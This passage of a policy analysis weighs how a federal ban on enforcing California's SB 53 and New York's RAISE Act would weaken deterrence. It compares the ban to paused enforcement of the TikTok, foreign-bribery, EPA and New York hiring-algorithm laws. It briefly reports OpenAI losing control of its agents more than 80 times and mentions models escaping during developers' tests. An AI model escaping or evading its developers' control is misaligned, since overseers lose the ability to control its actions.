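| Maximum penalty | No ban | Three-year ban, claim survives | Three-year ban, 30% chance of survival | Ten-year ban, claim survives | Ten-year ban, 30% chance of survival |
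|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | $376,000 | $113,000 | $193,000 | $58,000 |
| $18 million | $9 million | $6.8 million | $2.0 million | $3.5 million | $1.0 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | $37.6 million | $11.3 million | $19.3 million | $5.8 million |

These inputs are all assumptions. No attorney general has yet brought a penalty action, so nobody knows how likely one is, and 50% may be far too high. The table's figures are also based on courts awarding the maximum penalty. If courts typically awarded a fifth of that, every figure would fall by four-fifths.

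For a three-year ban, legal doubt reduces the expected penalty more than delay does. The wait reduces it by a quarter, and a 30% chance that the claim survives reduces the remainder by 70%. But 30% may be too low for a short ban, since New York's three-year deadline for suing might not pass before the ban ends. If the chance were 60%, the expected penalty for one violation would be about $225,000.

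Additional violations increase the possible penalty but don't make the state's claims any safer, because the same legal questions would probably decide all of them. A company with 100 violations would therefore have a 70% chance of owing nothing and a 30% chance of facing the whole claim. A risk-averse company would worry about that more than the averages suggest.

Deterrence would recover as the ban neared its end. A company that broke the law with one year of the ban left would face an expected penalty of about $136,000, more than twice that at the ban's start, unless it expected Congress to extend the ban.

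A legislature could compensate by raising the maximum penalty for future violations. To restore the original $500,000 at the start of a ten-year ban, the maximum would have to be about $8.6 million, close to the $10 million that both states considered and then cut. But a higher maximum would not help if the ban suspended the duty.

### Penalties compared with revenue and gains

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, or about 18 hours' revenue. The share is far smaller for the biggest companies because the laws count affiliates' revenue. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million in under 90 seconds.

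California's SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

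Deterrence in Becker's model depends on what a company gains from a breach, not on its revenue, so the current penalties may be less trivial than comparisons like these make them look. Many of the duties cost little to obey, so a company would save little by breaching them. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), a law blog, called $1 million "a high ceiling" that was likely to encourage compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune in February 2026 that SB 53 set a very low floor, since a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company can also revise its plan, so it rarely needs to break a promise that has become inconvenient.

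Suppose preparing a quarterly summary of risks from internal use costs $100,000 in staff time. A company would prepare it if the expected penalty for not doing so were $500,000, but not if it were $58,000. If skipping a safety test let the company release a model a week early and earn $20 million more, neither penalty would deter it. On these assumptions, a ten-year ban would change a company's decision only for breaches that save or earn it between $58,000 and $500,000.

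Hiding an incident could be worth much more than that, because a truthful report might help injured people sue or prompt another regulator to investigate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a law requiring it to disclose its training data, because the penalty for silence is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that disclosure could bring. The same reasoning applies to safety incidents, where the penalties are weakest whether or not Congress imposes a ban.

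### What a lawsuit adds to the penalty

One conclusion from these figures is that a ban would do the public little harm, because $1 million barely deters a company worth hundreds of billions. The opposing argument is that the penalty matters less than the other consequences of being sued. A company that the attorney general sues has to hand over documents and let its staff testify. It may also have to explain the case to investors and customers, and it risks a court finding that it broke its own frontier AI framework.

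If L is everything a suit costs the company apart from the penalty, the expected cost of a violation is p × (F + L). With L at $20 million, that is $10.5 million without a ban and about $1.2 million at the start of a ten-year ban with a 30% chance of survival. The ban still removes about 88% of the expected cost, but that is now $9.3 million instead of $442,000. People who disagree about how much the ban would matter are therefore mostly disagreeing about L.

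Nobody has measured L for SB 53, but California's suit against OpenAI under older laws gives some idea of it. OpenAI admitted during the attorney general's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company also said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Facts like these could hurt a company much more than a $1 million penalty. They could also help other plaintiffs, and legislators deciding whether the law is strong enough.

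That investigation can also support the view that little would be lost, since the state did not rely on SB 53's penalty section and could probably investigate the same way during a ban. However, it followed a cyberattack that outsiders had noticed. If nobody has been hurt yet, a missing report or a skipped test may give the state no grounds for a case under a general law.

The timing of a suit matters especially to investors. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under consumer-protection and other general laws. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that the suit came weeks before the company was expected to file for a stock-market listing. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose material lawsuits. The size of a $1 million claim would rarely make it material, but an accusation that a company ignored its own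 safety rules might. Investors would worry much less about a suit filed ten years later over a model that nobody uses any more.

Each penalty action that reached judgment would also clarify for the whole industry what some of the published promises mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about that in February. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that only five to eight companies meet SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, so one judgment would get the attention of all of them.

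*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the disclosures. If a ban suspended only the penalties, the state would have little power over a company that lied or refused to disclose. It might also lose the staff who check the disclosures. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A state would have trouble justifying such a team for penalty cases it could not bring for ten years.

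### Pressure that would remain during a ban

The European Union would probably put more financial pressure on developers than either state does now. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and limit serious risks. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists a maximum fine of 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act's transparency rules, and the act sets similar limits, in euros, for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The act allowed the European Commission to fine these providers starting in August 2026.

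The European duties overlap heavily with the state ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that American state bills and international rules repeatedly require safety frameworks, transparency and risk assessments. A developer that sells in Europe would therefore have to keep doing much of this work during an American ban. But SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and updates, whereas the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires them to send these documents to the EU's AI Office. During a ban, EU regulators could therefore know more about an American company's safety practices than Californians do.

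Federal agencies could also act, since an enforcement ban would bind only the states. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in autumn 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. It also reports that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had set out. How long the investigation or the framework lasts depends on the administration in office.

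Tort suits, in which injured people seek damages, can cost a company far more than a civil penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Suits under ordinary negligence law would have a good chance of surviving an enforcement ban, but they need an injured plaintiff, so they put little direct pressure on a company that skips a test but harms nobody. They are also poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because a company that might be unable to pay for a billion dollars of damage has less reason to prevent it than the size of the damage implies.

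Insurers that cover these claims could ask for test results or charge careless developers higher premiums. They would have more influence over smaller developers that need the coverage than over companies rich enough to pay their own claims.

Business customers also have reasons to want developers to follow their published frameworks. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, advised companies that use frontier models to keep up with these frameworks. The law firm Steptoe counts a loss of goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. A bank could make following the framework a term of its contract with the developer, and a federal ban on state enforcement would not stop the bank from suing over a breach. But customers mainly want a model that is safe for them to use, so they have less reason to pay for precautions against a model escaping during the developer's own tests.

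Voluntary commitments came before both laws. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules, reproduces a finding by California's legislature that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Companies sometimes still go further than the law requires. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

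Such restraint may not last if competitors don't match it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A law that applies to every large developer helps with this problem, but under a ban each company would be unsure whether its rivals were still complying.

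A ban would also weaken the threat of tougher state laws. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that in December 2026 Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks. Companies often behave better when they think a scandal could lead to stricter rules. That incentive would fade if the state could pass the rules but not enforce them.

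### Whether SB 53 has changed what companies do

The clearest sign that SB 53 has had an effect is that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major developer to detail its plans. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed.

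The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the new versions sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines fell so close together that California's influence is hard to separate from Europe's.

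*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how developers' safety commitments changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company disclosed the changes in its own account of the revision. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

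Companies did not explain most of these changes clearly. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not mention 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They were less likely to explain changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect, even though the law requires companies to justify material changes. Companies failed to fully explain 60% of changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, neither difference means much. Language models did much of the coding of the changes, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently.

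These results suggest that SB 53 has so far affected companies' paperwork more than the strength of their promises. Becker's model would predict this, since a company can reduce its expected penalty by promising less. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a danger threshold partly by whether a model could accelerate AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version refers only to "historical rates", which would make a breach much harder to prove.

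xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 that made 44 material changes. If those changes amounted to a material modification under SB 53, which does not define the term, the company had to publish a justification. An attorney general could ask for it now. During an enforcement ban, xAI could probably ignore the request.

Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, goes beyond SB 53 by promising a list of changes as well as the justification the law requires. Zhu found the wording of this promise almost identical to the statute's. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions of the framework from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

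There is less evidence about incident reporting, because the OpenAI hack probably fell outside the law. A state emergency official took that view, according to Mission Local, though LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was unclear. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. That shows companies will sometimes report without the threat of a penalty, but OpenAI's case is weak evidence because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret.

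OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the company had not said whether it would monitor such models if the legislature refused.

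## What companies did when other laws stood but went unenforced

No ban on enforcing state AI laws has taken effect, so the closest evidence of how developers would behave under one comes from other laws that governments left in place but did not enforce. Under those laws, large companies were careful when a later penalty could have been ruinous, but companies seem to have been much less careful when the penalty was small or nobody was checking.

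### Apple, Google and the TikTok law

In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred US app stores from carrying the video app TikTok, and cloud companies from hosting it, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app. SiliconANGLE (2025) put TikTok's US users at 175 million, which gives a theoretical maximum penalty of $875 billion.

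Apple and Google removed TikTok on 19 January 2025, the day the ban took effect. President Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, also directed the attorney general to tell each company that served TikTok in a letter that it had not violated the law and had no liability.

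Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores after Trump's executive order. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Issues Executive Order to Buy Time on TikTok Ban*, described the order as only a promise not to enforce the law. The law allowed a 90-day extension in certain circumstances, which would have given the companies immunity, but Trump had not used it.

The Justice Department wrote to Apple and Google on 30 January, promising to take no action over anything they did up to 5 April. Engadget's *The letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* quotes an assurance that they could serve TikTok "without incurring any legal liability". Neither company restored the app in response. Apple replied on 8 February and Google on 10 February. The attorney general answered both on 11 February, adding that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for that period (Bondi,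 *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2025). Both companies restored the app on 13 February, according to OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025), after it had been missing for 25 days.

The later letter offered the companies more protection because a new attorney general can withdraw a promise not to sue, but a claim the government has given up is supposed to be permanently lost. SiliconANGLE noted that the government has five years to sue, a year longer than Trump's term, so without the later letter the next administration could have sued over what the companies did in early 2025.

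It is doubtful that Bondi could give up the claims. She relied on her control of federal litigation and her power to settle cases. One article in the legal publication Lawfare criticised that reasoning, and another called relying on the president's promises a "remarkably risky bet". Trump's June 2025 order, *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay*, ends with the standard clause denying anyone a right to enforce it against the government. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*, Google's lawyers have called the remaining risk "hypothetical". Apple and Google held out for a stronger written assurance, but accepted one that a court might not honour.

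Law360 reported that Oracle continued to provide cloud services to TikTok while Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores. Oracle faced the same penalty per user, but TikTok was one of its major cloud customers, so obeying the law would have cost it more than it cost them.

### The pause in foreign-bribery cases

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Goldman Sachs agreed in 2020 to pay more than $2.9 billion over bribes connected with a Malaysian state fund.

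On 10 February 2025 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), that stopped most new cases under the Act for 180 days. *Commentary on the “Pause” of FCPA Enforcement* explains that the attorney general could make exceptions and had to review existing investigations. The law firm Bradley (2025) described the order as a major shift towards putting American competitiveness and foreign policy first. The Justice Department issued new guidelines in June 2025 and resumed bringing cases under them.

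Law firms generally advised clients to keep their anti-bribery programmes running. The order did not repeal the statute, and prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges. The next president's administration could therefore prosecute a bribe paid in February 2025 until February 2030. Other countries could also prosecute. Britain, for example, can charge companies that do business there for bribes paid elsewhere.

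In April 2025, California Attorney General Bonta also warned businesses that foreign bribery was still illegal and that his office could treat it as an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which he later used against OpenAI. He was threatening to use a general state law to enforce a federal statute that the federal government had chosen to neglect.

The advice to keep complying is better documented than how companies responded to it. Bribery is secret, and prosecutors often discover it years later, so it is too early to know whether companies paid more bribes during the pause.

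### Pollution rules during the pandemic

On 26 March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, testing and reporting if COVID-19 was the cause. *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020), the memo by the agency's enforcement chief, Susan Bodine, limited this leniency to companies that made every effort to comply, documented how the pandemic had prevented them, and returned to compliance as soon as possible. The policy did not cover crimes or raise the limits on pollution.

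In the memo, the EPA also said it would apply the policy to conduct during the pause "even after the policy terminates", and would generally not ask companies to make up missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months. A company that met the conditions could therefore expect no federal penalty later. But this depended on the EPA agreeing that the pandemic had caused the violation, and the agency told Congress it would decide this case by case once the pandemic was over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). States could enforce their own rules throughout, and nine of them sued to end the policy, which expired on 31 August 2020.

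Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tried to measure the effect of lax enforcement on air quality. They could not observe which plants had relaxed their compliance, so they used a federal register of facilities that release toxic chemicals to compare counties with six or more of these sites to counties with one to five. They reasoned that if lax enforcement led to more pollution, air quality should worsen more in the counties with more sites.

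They used daily readings from 24 February to 25 April 2020 and found that fine-particle pollution rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre more in the heavily industrial counties. Their paper gives this as 12% in most places and 9% in one. The version published in 2021, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives 11.8%.

The study also linked the extra pollution to more COVID-19 cases and deaths, but those estimates changed. A July 2020 version reported 39% more cases and 19% more deaths, according to Reilly (2020), *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* later gave the figures as 53% more cases and 10% more deaths.

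The pollution estimate was steadier, but it has weaknesses too. States were closing businesses and ordering people to stay at home in the same weeks, which could have affected industrial counties differently from others. Persico and Johnson adjusted for those orders and for how far people travelled, but the working paper's pollution equation does not adjust for weather, which strongly affects particle levels from day to day. A county's average also cannot show that any particular plant broke a rule.

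EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler rejected the conclusion, saying the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all". That is true of the policy's wording, but the study examined what companies did after the agency relaxed its checks. Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reported that he had not read the study. A smaller study of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, is a more useful check. It found signs that the oil industry may have polluted as much after the state's shutdown as before, but not enough evidence to say the same of manufacturers.

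Companies also seem to have stopped reporting without meeting the policy's conditions. EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*, a research network's analysis of EPA data, found that few facilities had claimed the COVID-19 exemption, yet reporting fell in 2020 even in places that had no shutdown. NRDC's *EPA’s Policy of Ignoring Pollution Comes to an End* cites a much higher count by the Associated Press, of more than 3,000 polluters. That count includes relief granted by state regulators under their own policies, so both findings can be right.

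A cleaner test came from the 35-day federal government shutdown of 2018–19, which sent EPA inspectors home. Penn State researchers and their colleagues found that coal-fired power plants released more soot each day while the inspectors were away. *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped* (Wittenberg, 2025) put the increase at nearly 20%. Emissions of gases that the plants had to monitor continuously did not rise substantially, so the same companies behaved differently during the same weeks depending on whether there would be a record of what they did.

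### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 stayed in force, but the city barely enforced it. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for employers' audits and notices as job applicants would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

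The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The rules apply only if a tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether that is so. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool did not count. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption.

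Some employers may also have completed an audit and kept it private. Nearly all the posted audits reported results above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold below which results suggest possible discrimination. A single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with a bad result had a financial reason not to post it.

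In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the calls auditors made to the city's hotline to file one never reached the agency. Cunningham and Witt (2026) also describe the audit as finding significant enforcement gaps. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so employers could face closer scrutiny than they did in the law's first two years.

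### Why companies behaved differently

| Law | Possible penalty | Could the government penalise the conduct later? | Assurance to companies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, before 11 February 2025 | $5,000 per user | Yes, for five years | A promise not to sue | Apple and Google kept the app out; Oracle kept serving TikTok |
| TikTok law, after 11 February 2025 | $5,000 per user | Doubtful | Claims given up in writing | Apple and Google restored the app |
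| Foreign-bribery law | Billions of dollars in the largest cases | Yes, normally for five years | None | Lawyers advised clients to keep complying; effect on bribery unknown |
| Pollution rules | About $100,000 a day under the main air-pollution law | Legally yes, but the EPA said it generally would not | Conditional | Less reporting and probably more pollution |
| Local Law 144 | $1,500 per violation per day | Yes, since there was no pause | None | Few employers posted audits |

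The size of the TikTok penalty largely explains Apple and Google's caution, so that caution is a poor guide to what Google would do about SB 53. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals the TikTok penalty for only 200 users. Its penalties are much closer in size to those under Local Law 144.

Companies had a reason to keep obeying the TikTok and bribery laws while enforcement was paused, because the time limit for bringing cases outlasted the pause and a new administration could bring cases over violations committed during it. For most breaches of SB 53, companies would face the same risk only if courts suspended California's one-year time limit during a federal ban.

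The power-plant study suggests that, apart from penalties, compliance depends on how easily outsiders can see a breach. Anyone with a phone could check whether TikTok was in an app store, and anyone can check whether a developer has published a frontier AI framework or a transparency report. A skipped safety test or an incomplete summary of the risks from internal use is harder for outsiders to detect, as the power plants' soot was. If developers responded to a ban as the power plants did to the shutdown, they would keep publishing documents but take less care over the work behind them.

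Developers would find it harder than New York employers to claim that the law did not apply to them, because only a handful of companies exceed the thresholds and their identities are well known. But developers write their own frameworks, so they could dispute whether a particular promise covered what they did, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

### How a federal ban would differ

In all four examples, a government could have enforced its own law but didn't, and it could have changed its mind. The EPA promised only seven days' notice before ending its policy, and Trump could have withdrawn the TikTok order at any time. California and New York could not end a federal ban, because only Congress could repeal it and only a court could strike it down. A developer would therefore be safer from a lawsuit during the ban than Apple was in January 2025.

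A statute can also give companies a right to rely on it, which an executive order usually does not. The nearest equivalent is the 90-day extension in the TikTok law, because Congress provided actual immunity for it. If a court upheld an enforcement ban by reading an immunity into it, developers would have statutory protection for at least as long as the ban lasted. Apple and Google lacked that protection and had to write to the Justice Department for a doubtful substitute.

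The threat of a lawsuit after the ban ends, though, might be more serious than the threat companies faced in these examples. The Trump administration had no wish to punish companies for serving TikTok, and a later president might not either. California's attorney general would stop enforcing the law only because the ban required it, and could announce on the ban's first day that the office intended to sue when it ended. The office would almost certainly refuse a developer that asked for a letter like Bondi's.

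The pauses were also short. The EPA's lasted five months. In September 2025 Trump extended the TikTok delay to 16 December, according to Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker* (2025), and a second order that month extended it to 23 January 2026, about a year after it began. Companies can keep a compliance team in place that long while they wait to see what happens, but they would have much less reason to keep one for ten years.

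### Which example the AI laws would resemble

If the ban suspended only the remedy, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would most resemble the foreign-bribery law during its pause. The duties would remain, a later government might punish breaches, and lawyers would probably advise companies to keep complying. Developers would have less reason to take that advice than a company facing a bribery case, because the penalties are much smaller. If the deadline for suing kept running, the situation would be closer to the EPA's policy, under which companies could expect never to be penalized for most of what they neglected during the pause.

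If the ban also suspended the duty, developers would be in roughly the position of Apple and Google after Bondi's letters, but with firmer legal protection. Those companies restored TikTok within two days. A developer could stop publishing transparency reports just as quickly, without worrying that the next attorney general might penalize it for doing so.

If the ban made the state laws void, none of the examples would fit well, because each of those laws remained in force. The closest comparison is an employer whose hiring software falls outside Local Law 144. That employer does not have to commission an audit or tell anyone why it has not posted one.
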